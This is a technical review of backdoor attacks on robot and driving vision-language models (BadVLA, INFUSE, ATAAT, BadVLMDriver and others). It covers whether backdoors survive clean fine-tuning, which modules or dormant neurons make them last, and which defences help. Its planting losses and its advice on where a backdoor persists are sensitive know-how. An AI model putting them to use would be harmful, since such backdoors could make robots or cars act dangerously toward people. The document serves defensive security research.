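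The projector's entry in the second column is also an inference. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each part of OpenVLA-OFT changed during clean fine-tuning and found small changes in the projector, which would not have changed if it had been frozen.

*BadVLA*'s appendix lists the training settings for planting the backdoor, but not those for the later fine-tuning on new suites, where the missing details matter most.

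The type of action head is probably not the main difference. *BadVLA* describes a model that outputs action tokens, as the original OpenVLA does. But the paper's clean models succeed 95% to 98% of the time on LIBERO, far above the 76.5% reported for the original OpenVLA and close to the 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. Both papers may therefore have used much the same model.

### Possible explanations for the disagreement

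Neither paper tests why the results differ, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The simplest explanation is that BadVLA kept the projector frozen during its persistence test. Stage two of the attack already does this, and it would have been natural to reuse the same training procedure for the new suites. If so, the weights that hold the backdoor could not have changed, and the later layers would again have trained only on ordinary features, which would explain why the robot almost always failed with the trigger present. The test would then show persistence only for customers who also freeze the projector. BadVLA suggests that the backdoor survived because it sits deep in the model's features, where new training doesn't overwrite it, but didn't check this separately.

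This explanation has a problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the projector, the vision encoder and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that processes the robot's joint positions. If the projector barely changes even when it is trainable, a backdoor there should survive fairly well. Yet BadVLA's backdoor on OpenVLA is in the projector, and it lost most of its effect in their tests.

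The small size of the backdoor may resolve this. The measurements compare the projector's change with the action head's, not with the change that planted the backdoor. Stage one of BadVLA is a short round of training that adjusts the projector's weights only slightly. Clean fine-tuning might change the projector far less than the action head and still disturb that adjustment.

Alternatively, the later layers may have become better at handling the strange features that the trigger produces. The robot fails only because these layers have not learned what to do with such features, and further training might happen to make the layers more tolerant of them. The projector would then still react to the trigger, but the robot would often complete its task anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because BadVLA also retrained the later layers and the trigger still stopped the robot almost every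 time. Zhou and colleagues' training would have to differ in some other way, such as being longer or starting from a model that had learned a wider range of tasks.

The length of training could matter for other backdoors too. Li and colleagues' attack, BackdoorVLA, uses poisoned demonstrations to make a robot carry out a specific sequence of actions. As they trained the model for longer, the attack's success rose and then fell. They suggest that the model came to rely more on the clean examples, which made up most of the data. The attack weakened even though the training data still included poisoned examples, and a customer's clean data would contain none. However, a precise sequence of actions is probably easier to disrupt than BadVLA's effect, which only requires the robot to fail.

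The choice of trigger may also have contributed. A block of pixels pasted onto the image looks much the same in every frame, while a mug's appearance changes with distance, angle and lighting. A small change to the projector could stop it reacting to some views of the mug but not to the block. BadVLA worked about equally well with both triggers before any further training, but they may not survive that training equally well.

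It is also possible that Zhou and colleagues tested a weaker version of BadVLA. They planted it at an earlier stage than its developers had, in a model trained on LIBERO-90, and were comparing it with their own attack. The backdoor evidently worked at first, since they report that its ASR dropped sharply after clean fine-tuning, but tuning the attack more carefully might still have made it more robust.

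Researchers could separate the main explanations with a fairly small experiment, by fine-tuning two copies of one BadVLA model on the same clean data, one with the projector frozen and one with it trainable. They would then measure success with and without the trigger, and the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features. If the similarity rose from 0.21 back towards 0.98, the projector would have largely stopped reacting to the trigger. If it stayed low but the robot succeeded again with the trigger present, the later layers would be responsible for the recovery.

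### Which test is closer to a customer's own training

Until someone runs that experiment, a team can work out which result is more relevant to its own training. For a backdoor like BadVLA's, that depends mainly on whether training can change the projector and, in models such as SpatialVLA, the vision encoder.

| Customer's method | What happens to a backdoor in the projector | More relevant result |
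|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | Training can change it | Zhou and colleagues, probably |
| Train an adapter that covers the projector | The original weights stay, but the adapter can counteract them | Unclear, as neither test is known to match |
| Train an adapter on the language model only | The projector works exactly as before | BadVLA's own, if its projector was frozen |
| Freeze the vision encoder only | Training can still change it | Zhou and colleagues, probably |
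| Freeze the whole VLM and train the action head | The projector works exactly as before | BadVLA's own, if its projector was frozen |

A team can't tell from the word "adapter" alone which layers were trained, because LoRA can be attached to some layers and not others. The token losses may still change the projector under knowledge insulation, which is easy to overlook.

The type of fine-tuning data also matters. A customer usually has a different arm, camera and workbench from those in the original training. Most of the results above come from moving between tasks in the same LIBERO simulator, a much smaller change. The real-arm test by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to the usual situation, but its low success rates make it a weak guide to how much of a backdoor would remain.

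The evidence suggests that clean fine-tuning of all the weights may considerably weaken a backdoor like BadVLA's without reliably removing it. Other backdoors may not weaken as much. INFUSE still had an average attack success rate of 95.3% after the same kind of clean fine-tuning on OpenVLA.

### Why good performance on ordinary tasks is not evidence of safety

After fine-tuning, a customer will normally check whether the robot can do its new job, but that check cannot show whether the backdoor is still there. BadVLA moved a backdoored model from the Object suite to LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 93.3% of attempts without the trigger. Its ASR of 98.2% implies that it never succeeded with the trigger present.

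The models in which the backdoor had weakened often did worse on ordinary tasks. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded 85.0% of the time on LIBERO-10 without the trigger and 66.4% with it. Another model did better without the trigger but failed every triggered attempt, so a customer comparing only ordinary success rates would choose it over OpenVLA.

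## Backdoors placed in the parts that fine-tuning barely changes

INFUSE, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, outlasted BadVLA in their tests. The attacker measures which parts of a model change least when a customer fine-tunes it, then trains the backdoor into only those parts.

### The same idea in text models

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) had already planted similar backdoors in language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. These backdoors could work up to 100% of the time after the user's fine-tuning, even when the attacker didn't know the user's data or training settings. But a user could remove them by choosing a higher learning rate.

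Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, traced this weakness to where the backdoor sat. Training normally computes the loss from a model's last layer, and it changes the last few layers most. A backdoor planted this way ends up mainly in those layers, which the user's own training will also change most. Their attack therefore computes a loss at every layer:

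L = sum over layers i of [ℓ(F(ĥᵢ), attacker's label) + ℓ(F(hᵢ), correct label)]

Here ĥᵢ and hᵢ are the outputs of layer i for a text with and without the trigger, F is a small classifier that all layers share, and ℓ measures the error. The loss trains even the first layers, which a user's fine-tuning hardly changes, to react to the trigger.

The team tested this on BERT, an early language model, by fine-tuning it on clean film reviews. With the trigger present, the model gave the attacker's label to 56.5% of reviews whose correct label was the other one. The figure was 18.0% for a version of the 2020 attack and 8.9% for a model with no backdoor. The user's learning rate was five times the attacker's.

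The backdoor didn't always carry over to new data. When the attacker used short reviews and the user fine-tuned on long ones, the figure was only 15.0%, compared with 8.6% without a backdoor. Li, Song and colleagues suggest that a single trigger has less effect in a long text.

They also found that the first layers of the fine-tuned model still reacted strongly to the trigger, while the reaction faded in the last few. So a backdoor can remain in the early layers even when the later layers have partly stopped acting on it.

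### Measuring what fine-tuning changes in a robot model

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to whole modules of a VLA. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on clean data from four LIBERO suites and a real robot, and used three measures to compare each module before and after fine-tuning.

The mean absolute change is the average distance that a module's N weights moved:

D = (1/N) × sum of |θ_after − θ_before|

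This is easy to calculate, but it counts every weight equally, even though the model's output may depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others.

The Fisher-weighted change corrects for that by giving each weight p an importance F_p:

D_Fisher = (1/N) × sum of |θ_after − θ_before| × √F_p, where F_p = average of (∂ℓ/∂θ_p)²

F_p is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. If a small change to a weight has a large effect on the loss, that weight has a large gradient, so its movement counts for more.

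The activation shift compares what the module produces for the same inputs before and after fine-tuning:

A = 1 − CKA(H_before, H_after)

H is the set of the module's outputs, and CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score is high if fine-tuning preserves which inputs produce similar outputs and which produce different ones. This checks the module's function as well as its weights, since many small weight changes can add up to a large change in output or cancel out.

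The attacker takes the logarithm of each of the three measures, rescales it so that the least changed module scores 0 and the most changed scores 1, and averages the three scores for each module. The attacker then selects modules, starting with the most stable, until together they account for a set share of the model's total Fisher-weighted change.

By these measures, the vision encoder, projector and language model changed little during fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues chose them for the backdoor. The action head and the robot-state projector (the small network for joint positions) changed 100 to 1,000 times more.

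The backbone may change somewhat more than this ratio suggests, because the ratio is an average per weight. In OpenVLA-OFT, introduced in Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, the action head has 151 million weights and the language model has more than 40 times as many. Even if each weight in the language model changed only one-hundredth as much as each weight in the action head, the language model's total change would be over 40% of the action head's.

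The activation shift is also computed from inputs without a trigger, since no backdoor exists yet at this stage. A low score means the module still handles ordinary scenes as it did before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning might more easily disrupt a planted reaction to a trigger such as a mug. BadVLA's backdoor in OpenVLA's projector lost most of its effect despite that module's low drift, so low drift alone is not enough to make a backdoor persist.

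### Planting the backdoor

To plant the backdoor, Zhou and colleagues placed an object such as a blue mug in simulated scenes and recorded new demonstrations in which the arm performs the attacker's action. Each scene otherwise matches an ordinary one. They then trained the base model on both kinds of demonstration with this loss:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(x′), y*)

The first term trains the model to output the correct action y for an ordinary input x. The second trains it to output the attacker's action y* for an input x′ that contains the trigger, and λ sets the second term's weight. Training updates only the stable modules, while the action head and the robot-state projector stay frozen.

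Freezing the action head probably helps the backdoor last. The backbone has to produce features that an ordinary action head will turn into the attacker's movement, so those features may resemble the ones the head already uses for normal movements. If so, a customer who retrains the head on normal movements will not teach it to ignore them. BadVLA's features lack this protection because they are unfamiliar.

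### Results after clean fine-tuning

For the simulated tests, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor during training on LIBERO-90, before the clean fine-tuning. The success rates below are averages across the tasks in each setting.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning and test | Clean model, no trigger | INFUSE model, no trigger | INFUSE model, with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Four other LIBERO suites | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
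| π0.5 | Four other LIBERO suites | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B | Bridge recordings, tested in SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Three tasks on a real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The backdoor worked most clearly on OpenVLA, where the robot nearly always failed when the trigger was present and otherwise performed almost as well as a clean one. It was a little weaker on π0.5, where the robot completed 20.6% of its attempts in the Spatial suite despite the trigger. Even without the trigger, the backdoored π0.5 scored about six points lower than a clean one, which a customer might notice by comparing it with published scores.

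Two simpler attacks did much worse on OpenVLA after the same fine-tuning. One pairs a fixed image patch with a malicious action and had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 7.8%. The other trains the model towards the action furthest from the correct one and had an ASR of 27.4%.

Fu and colleagues also tested INFUSE on OpenVLA while studying whether its effects last through clean fine-tuning. The robot never completed its task in 500 triggered attempts on each of the four LIBERO suites, but it succeeded at least 92.6% of the time without the trigger. These results are useful support from another group, although the tests used the same simulator.

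The attacker may still lose some control over what the robot does. Zhou and colleagues plotted the arm's path with the trigger present and found that the customer's training had moved it partway back to normal. The ASR would not reflect this change as long as the task still failed. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail could therefore keep that ability longer than one who needs a precise movement.

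### How much the location matters

Zhou and colleagues repeated the OpenVLA test with the backdoor planted in different parts of the model, then fine-tuned all three versions on clean data.

| Where the attacker trained the backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable modules only | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| All modules | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Sensitive modules only, such as the action head | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

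Even 10.8% overstates how much of the backdoor remained in the last version. In the Object suite, the robot succeeded slightly more often with the trigger (77.5%) than without it (76.0%), yet the ASR was 15.3% because the formula also counts general damage to the model. On average, the trigger reduced success by only about 2.5 points.

The result of planting the backdoor in all modules is more surprising, because these include the stable ones. One likely reason is that the backdoor training spread it across the model, so it depended partly on the action head and worked less well once the customer's training changed the head. Planting it only in the stable modules avoids this dependence.

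Replacing the action head is a poor defence for a customer, because it would leave every weight that INFUSE poisoned in place. A new head might respond differently to the triggered features, but the customer has no good reason to rely on that.

The comparison treats the vision encoder, projector and language model as one group, so it can't show which matters most. Knowing this would be useful because many customers train some of these parts and freeze others.

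### What the real-arm scores mean

The real-arm ASR of 79.8% sounds more dangerous than the underlying results, because the robot usually failed anyway.

| Task | Clean model, no trigger | INFUSE model, no trigger | INFUSE model, with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Pick an object into a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

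The last task has the highest ASR, but the robot failed it 82% of the time even without the trigger, so the trigger lowered success by only 16 percentage points. Knocking an object over is stronger evidence of a working backdoor, despite its lower ASR, because the trigger cut success on that task by 36 points.

The drops in success rate are probably real. Every rate is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 attempts per figure, and with that many attempts a drop from 18% to 2% is very unlikely to be chance.

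The low success rates are a bigger problem for judging whether the backdoor would persist. A real customer would usually keep collecting data and training until the robot was useful. A robot that succeeds 28% of the time may have had too little data or training, so the backdoor may not have been tested against as much training as a finished product would get.

### Whether adapters explain the stable backbone

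The backbone might have changed so little because of how Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model. They measured the drift on OpenVLA-OFT, whose standard recipe uses LoRA, but they don't confirm in the main text that they followed that recipe.

In that recipe, Kim, Finn and Liang train 279 million weights: 111 million in the adapter, 151 million in the action head and 17 million in the robot-state projector. The action head and projector are new networks trained from scratch, while the adapter makes limited changes to a backbone that already works. Some of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold gap would therefore come from the recipe. This explanation would be weaker if Zhou and colleagues had already trained the new networks on LIBERO-90 before the first measurement.

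A low learning rate or a short run is a less likely explanation, at least if the training followed the published recipe. That recipe lists one learning rate for the whole model and trains for 50,000 to 150,000 steps on each LIBERO suite.

The result is still relevant to a customer who uses this recipe, because they would be doing much the same training. But Zhou and colleagues' claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary user finetuning" is too broad if most of their tests used adapters.

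Evidence from text classifiers suggests that training all the weights would weaken the backdoor more. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and compared several ways of fine-tuning them on clean data. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the ASR on a LLaMA model was close to 100% after LoRA and 14.19% after training all the weights. The difference was much smaller on BERT, where the ASR for the same kind of trigger was 100% after LoRA and 68.24% after full training.

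These attacks did not target the stable parts of a model, so INFUSE might hold up better. Layerwise weight poisoning is a closer comparison, because its attacker chose to plant the backdoor in layers that change little and its user trained the whole of BERT. The backdoor worked about half the time in the most favourable film-review test, well below INFUSE's scores but much better than the older attacks.

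The π0.5 results may already include full fine-tuning, which Kim, Finn and Liang report is the default for its predecessor, π0. If Zhou and colleagues used a similar default for π0.5, INFUSE still had an ASR of 85.9% after training that could change every weight. That is lower than on OpenVLA, which is consistent with full fine-tuning doing more damage to the backdoor. But BadVLA did better on π0.5 than on OpenVLA in the same tests, so differences between the models could matter as much as the type of fine-tuning.

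A direct test would fine-tune copies of one INFUSE model on the same clean data, some through an adapter and others with all weights trainable. Measuring at intervals how often the trigger still works would show whether the backdoor's success rate levels off or keeps falling. Repeating the test at several learning rates would also show how much a customer could weaken the backdoor before ordinary performance suffered. In BERT, Li, Song and colleagues found that layerwise poisoning kept working until the learning rate was so high that the model no longer learned its task properly.

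### Whether the backdoor survives a change of robot

Most of the INFUSE results are limited, like the BadVLA tests, by how little the customer's training differs from the attacker's. LIBERO-90 and the four other suites use the same simulated Franka arm, and the real robot was also a Franka.

Backdoors seem to survive fine-tuning better when the attacker plants them using the customer's own dataset. In the LLaMA tests by Zhao, Gan and colleagues, the average attack success rate (ASR) after LoRA was 99.52% when the attacker had used that dataset and 90.28% when the attacker had only a similar one.

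SpatialVLA provides the best evidence about a larger change. Zhou and colleagues used LIBERO to plant a backdoor in the model, then fine-tuned it on Bridge, which contains recordings of a real WidowX arm. The version of Bridge that Kim, Finn and Liang describe has 50,365 demonstrations, about 25 times as many as the four LIBERO suites combined. The final tests used a simulated WidowX in SimplerEnv, so the robot, images and tasks had all changed.

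Only the eggplant task is easy to interpret, because the clean model rarely completed the other three. On that task, the INFUSE model succeeded 96% of the time without the trigger and never with it. This result covers only one task, but it is a stronger sign than the real-arm results that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the robot could do the task and the customer's data was very different from the attacker's.

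The attacker in these experiments also had an advantage that a real one might lack. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the customer's data, but they chose the stable modules by measuring drift on the same LIBERO suites they later used for the customer's training. This probably made little difference, because the choice was between the whole backbone and a few small networks around it, and other robot data would most likely have led to the same split.

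### Hiding a backdoor in dormant neurons

In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) search at a much smaller scale, among individual neurons, for places where a backdoor is likely to survive fine-tuning. They run clean data through OpenVLA and record how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons that hardly respond are called dormant, and the attacker trains the backdoor only into their weights, which are about 1.8% of the backbone's trainable weights. ATAAT also includes a method for poisoning training data, which doesn't use dormant neurons.

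Before any further training, the dormant-neuron attack succeeded 72.5% of the time in LIBERO's Spatial suite and 74.8% in the Object suite. These scores are for attacks with a chosen target action, so they can't be compared with INFUSE's ASR, which counts any failure. In the Spatial suite, the backdoored model succeeded 78.1% of the time on ordinary tasks, compared with 91.5% for a clean model. This contradicts Chen, Long and colleagues' claim that their method perfectly preserves the model's normal abilities.

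They also argue that the backdoor would persist through a customer's clean fine-tuning because new training mostly updates active neurons, leaving the dormant ones largely unchanged. They report no measurement of whether the backdoor persists.

Another of their measurements gives the argument some indirect support. While planting backdoors in OpenVLA, they compared the gradients for ordinary tasks and for the backdoor. With an adapted version of BadVLA, the cosine similarity between the two was about −0.4, so a small training step that improves ordinary performance also tends to weaken the backdoor. With ATAAT, the similarity stayed close to zero, so an ordinary step should have little immediate effect on the backdoor. However, they measured this during the attacker's training, and a customer's data could produce different gradients.

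Dormant neurons may also change during fine-tuning. A neuron that is inactive on the attacker's data may become active with a new camera or robot. AdamW, the optimiser that Chen, Long and colleagues used, divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so even a weight with small gradients can change a lot if they keep the same sign. It also usually shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step.

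The dormant neurons make up 3.2% of the trainable weights in the last third of the language model's layers but only 0.5% in the first third. In BERT, fine-tuning changed the last layers most. If OpenVLA behaves the same way, ATAAT puts much of its backdoor where a customer's full fine-tuning is most likely to disturb it. A customer who trains only a new adapter would not change those weights.

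## Evidence from driving models

Driving models start from the same kinds of downloaded VLM as robot-arm models, but there is less evidence about whether backdoors persist in them. The three main backdoor studies all poisoned VLMs that answer questions about the road, and only one then fine-tuned a poisoned model on clean data. All three measured the models' text output rather than driving performance.

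### How driving systems use a VLM

Some systems use the VLM to advise a conventional planner. The VLM receives camera images and a question, such as what the safe action is, and answers in words. The planner turns the advice into control signals and runs much more often than the VLM. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. The VLM supplies high-level decisions in Senna and a rough first trajectory in DriveVLM.

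Other systems use the VLM as the backbone of the trajectory planner, as a robot VLA does. The component that produces the path takes the VLM's internal features as input, so the VLM doesn't have to generate any text.

A backdoor in a VLM used as a backbone can affect the trajectory more directly than one in a VLM that advises a planner, because there is no intermediate text answer. In an adviser, the backdoor has to change the answer, and the planner then has to act on the changed answer.

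### What developers freeze and what they train

In the OpenVLA tests, freezing the vision encoder made a robot arm perform much worse. But several recent driving models do well with frozen parts, and fine-tuning would not overwrite a backdoor in those parts.

*FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes only the vision encoder from the VLM InternVL3 and keeps its weights frozen. It trains the modules that combine the camera views, plan and produce waypoints. Leaving out InternVL3's language model also removes any backdoor in it, but any backdoor in the encoder's weights remains.

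Dong and colleagues report that a frozen encoder clearly beat full fine-tuning on a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving situations. Their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen encoder comes from a vision-language model with 72 billion weights and the fine-tuned model appears to use a different encoder. The result still gives developers a reason to freeze a strong encoder, since training one is expensive.

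AutoMoT freezes all of Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM, and trains an action expert with about 1.6 billion weights from scratch. The action expert reads the VLM's features at every layer. On Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, AutoMoT succeeded on 70.0% of routes, slightly more than the best competing model with a VLM (67.3%).

In *Planning in the Backbone*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) build DiffAdapterVLA on the frozen backbone of Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving VLA released by NVIDIA. They train only small modules that refine a trajectory inside the backbone's last layers. Several team members work at a research institute of the carmaker Dongfeng, so this kind of reuse also happens outside universities.

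*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model but still starts from a downloaded vision encoder, a small DINOv2 network, which it adapts with LoRA. On the Waymo benchmark it scored 8.11 on a scale from 4 to 10, compared with 7.86 for FROST-Drive. A model can therefore get a good result without freezing the encoder completely.

| Model | Downloaded part | What the developers train | Expected effect on a backdoor in the downloaded part |
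|---|---|---|---|
| FROST-Drive | InternVL3 vision encoder | Camera adapter, planner, waypoint decoder | Stays exactly as planted |
| AutoMoT | Qwen3-VL-4B | Action expert, optional trajectory refiner | Stays exactly as planted |
| DiffAdapterVLA | Alpamayo-1.5-10B backbone | Small trajectory modules | Stays exactly as planted |
| GGDriver | DINOv2 vision encoder | LoRA adapter, trajectory decoder, scorer | Stays in the original weights, but the adapter may counteract it |

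The last column extends the drift argument of Zhou and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changed a robot model's backbone far less than its action head. A frozen part doesn't drift at all, so any backdoor in it will remain in the weights. But a planner trained from scratch is much less certain to turn the triggered features into a dangerous path.

That uncertainty may be smaller for DiffAdapterVLA than for the other two frozen models. Its trajectory data passes through the frozen layers, and its design keeps that data from changing how the backbone processes the scene, so a trigger would produce the same scene features as in the released model. An attacker who had trained the backdoor on driving data could also better guess how a later planner would use those features.

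Other developers do retrain the VLM. According to Huang and colleagues, ReCogDrive and RoboTron-Drive both fine-tune theirs on questions about driving. If the drift argument is right, much of a backbone backdoor should survive this fine-tuning, but one of AutoMoT's experiments gives some reason to doubt that it does.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of AutoMoT's VLM on two sets of driving questions. Its score on questions about hypothetical manoeuvres rose from 18.2 to 67.8, while its score on ordinary questions about driving scenes barely changed. Some unrelated abilities got much worse. Accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 81.4% to 52.4%, and the score for reading infographics fell from 89.3 to 50.2.

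The clean data never exercises a backdoor, just as it never exercises those lost abilities. Driving data that damages counting this badly might also damage a planted reaction to an object. But counting takes several steps that all have to work, and a backdoor can be much simpler. Huang and colleagues tested only the copy's answers, without planting a backdoor or letting the copy control a car, so their experiment can't show whether a backdoor would survive training on driving data.

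### Three backdoors in driving VLMs

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced BadVLMDriver, the earliest of the three attacks, which uses everyday objects as triggers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used faint reflections instead. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined graffiti with a change in the language of the question.

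| Study | Poisoned model | Stage of poisoning | Clean fine-tuning afterwards | Output tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 | Extra training of a pretrained VLM by its supplier | LLaVA-1.5 only; ASR fell to as low as 0% | Text |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaMA-Adapter (7B) | Fine-tuning on driving questions | None | Text |
| Wang and colleagues | Two small question-answering models | Fine-tuning on driving questions, with LoRA | None | Text |

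The ASR in these studies is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen text, so it measures control over the output.

#### Physical objects

Ni and colleagues assume that a carmaker gets its vision-language model (VLM) from a malicious supplier. They used an image-editing model to add a trigger object to 3,000 road photographs and trained the VLM to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when the object appeared. They also trained it on the unedited photographs with normal answers. Without the unedited photographs, the VLM recommended the dangerous action for nearly every image.

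The tests used five trigger objects, including a traffic cone and a football. On edited test images, the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 57.8% to 89.5%. In the best-known result, the model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon.

Ni and colleagues report a false attack rate of 0.3% alongside the 92%. This is the share of images without the trigger that still produce the dangerous answer. The 0.3% comes from a later comparison; their main results give 1.1% for the same object and action. A VLM that answered one question per second would wrongly recommend sudden acceleration about once every five and a half minutes at 0.3%, and about once every minute and a half at 1.1%. Road testing should reveal either rate if someone checks the answers.

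To test whether the backdoor persisted, the researchers took a LLaVA-1.5 model backdoored with the football trigger and trained it further on up to 3,000 clean rear-camera images. These came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives that had also supplied the attacker's images. Before this training, the attack success rate was 70.5% for braking and 65.2% for acceleration. It generally fell as they added clean images, reaching as low as 0% with all 3,000.

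Ni and colleagues consider this defence infeasible for companies that rely on other people's VLMs, because it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. But a company that turns a downloaded VLM into a driving model often does that work anyway. AutoMoT's developers, for example, prepared 80,100 samples just to teach it to choose manoeuvres. They trained the action expert on these samples and left the VLM frozen, so the training would not have affected a backdoor in the VLM.

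The test conditions probably favored the customer. The clean images came from the same dataset as the attacker's, and the further training followed the same general method. In LLaVA's usual recipe, that method updates the projector and language model, where the attacker had put the backdoor. The attack included nothing to help the backdoor persist. The same recipe keeps the vision encoder frozen, so it would not have changed a backdoor there, like BadVision's.

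#### Reflections

Liu and colleagues tried to slow models down by training them to produce a long irrelevant passage whenever an image contained a reflection. They poisoned two VLMs during fine-tuning on DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about driving scenes. They overlaid a faint reflection, of a bicycle for instance, on 10% of the training images and put the passage before the correct answers for those images.

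The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflection and the passage. Poisoning more of the data raised the ASR sharply, from 2.9% with 5% of the images poisoned to 70.9% with 20% for LLaMA-Adapter with a bicycle reflection. The published scores for the two passages are identical at every poisoning rate except 10%, so some of them may come from a single set of tests.

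The trigger worked even in a camera view that was not used for the poisoning. A model trained with reflections in the front camera had an attack success rate of 43.1% when the reflection appeared in that camera and 37.3% when it appeared in the rear one. Liu and colleagues added all the reflections digitally, so it is unclear whether a real reflection on a windscreen would have the same effect.

They also reported the delay in words rather than seconds. In one test, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. A car that had to wait for the full answer before braking would be unsafe even without the backdoor, because 177 words already takes far too long in an emergency.

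#### Graffiti and a change of language

The DriveVLM that Wang and colleagues attack is a small question-answering model, not the trajectory-proposing system of the same name. Its two versions have 235 million and 769 million weights. The attacker freezes the original weights and uses DriveLM data to train the backdoor into a LoRA adapter. The full trigger combines graffiti on a building with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese.

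With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on both versions. All the published ASRs are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each was measured on only 20 triggered examples. In a test that small, a backdoor that works 90% of the time would still score 100% about one time in eight.

Most of the attack's effect came from translating the question into another language. On the larger version, averaged over three poisoning rates, the attack success rate was 11.7% with graffiti alone, 95.0% with the translated question alone, and 90.0% with both. An attacker who painted a wall beside the road would therefore achieve little without also controlling the question, which in a car would often be a fixed prompt written by the developer.

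The poisoned models scored higher than clean ones on some measures of how closely their answers matched the reference wording and slightly lower on others, so these scores would not reveal the backdoor.

### Why a wrong answer need not become a wrong manoeuvre

Suppose a car with an adviser VLM approaches a child holding a red balloon, and the VLM recommends sudden acceleration. Other software must convert that sentence into a command. If the software accepts only a short list of manoeuvres, it may reject the sentence or reduce it to an ordinary "accelerate". The planner then looks for a path that fits the command. Its own perception still detects the child as an obstacle, so a planner that treats obstacles as hard limits would slow down regardless of the advice, but one trained to imitate drivers who followed good advice might not slow down.

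A separate rule check can also reject any path that would hit a detected object. This works better against backdoors that trigger acceleration than against those that trigger braking. Ni and colleagues tested both. A safety rule normally has to permit hard braking, because it may be needed to avoid a crash, but sudden braking on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision.

A second sensor would help if some component could act on its data independently of the VLM. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would detect the child even if the balloon changed the VLM's answer. AutoMoT's action expert receives lidar data, but it combines this with the VLM's features inside one trained network. Nobody has tested which would determine the network's output if the two conflicted.

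Some planners check their own proposals, but this offers limited protection against backdoors. GGDriver generates 64 possible paths, and its scorer ranks each one using the parts of the image that the path crosses. Sun and colleagues note that this ranking is learned and checks no explicit rule. The scorer also uses features from the same vision encoder as the rest of the planner, so a backdoor in the encoder could corrupt both the proposals and their scores.

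The effect of delay also depends on the model's design. AutoMoT's action expert can reuse stored features from the VLM instead of waiting for new ones. When those features were a second old, the average error in the planned path rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres. A reflection that lengthened the VLM's written answers might therefore have little effect on such a car. Reusing features could prolong a different attack, however, because features from an image containing the trigger object would keep influencing the path until the next update, even after the car had passed the object.

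### Tests closer to a moving car

Three studies outside the driving VLM literature come closer to actual driving, but only *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used a real vehicle. It describes a test on a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle, which the researchers had adapted to respond to high-level instructions. The visual trigger was the size of an A4 sheet. The attack affected the vehicle's behaviour but failed in two cases, which the researchers attribute to the trigger's distance and angle. The test supports the idea that a corrupted instruction can change how a vehicle moves when its software is set up to follow that instruction.

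*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) concerns driving agents that learn from recorded data by reinforcement learning and do not use a VLM. The trigger is a pattern of movement by other cars, such as two of them passing at once. A single passing car also set off the backdoor until the researchers added correct examples of similar traffic. A trigger like this would be hard to find by inspecting individual images, since each frame shows ordinary traffic.

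*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts the next few frames of video from the last few. When an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appears in the input, the backdoored model predicts frames without the rider. A planner or safety check that relied on this prediction could treat the road as clear.

A full test of a driving VLA would need to be closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions determine what its cameras record next. In an open-loop test, the model plans from recorded images and researchers compare its path with the one a human driver took. This would detect a bad plan but not its consequences. A car that swerved in response to a trigger object might recover once the object was out of view, or it might already be in the wrong lane.

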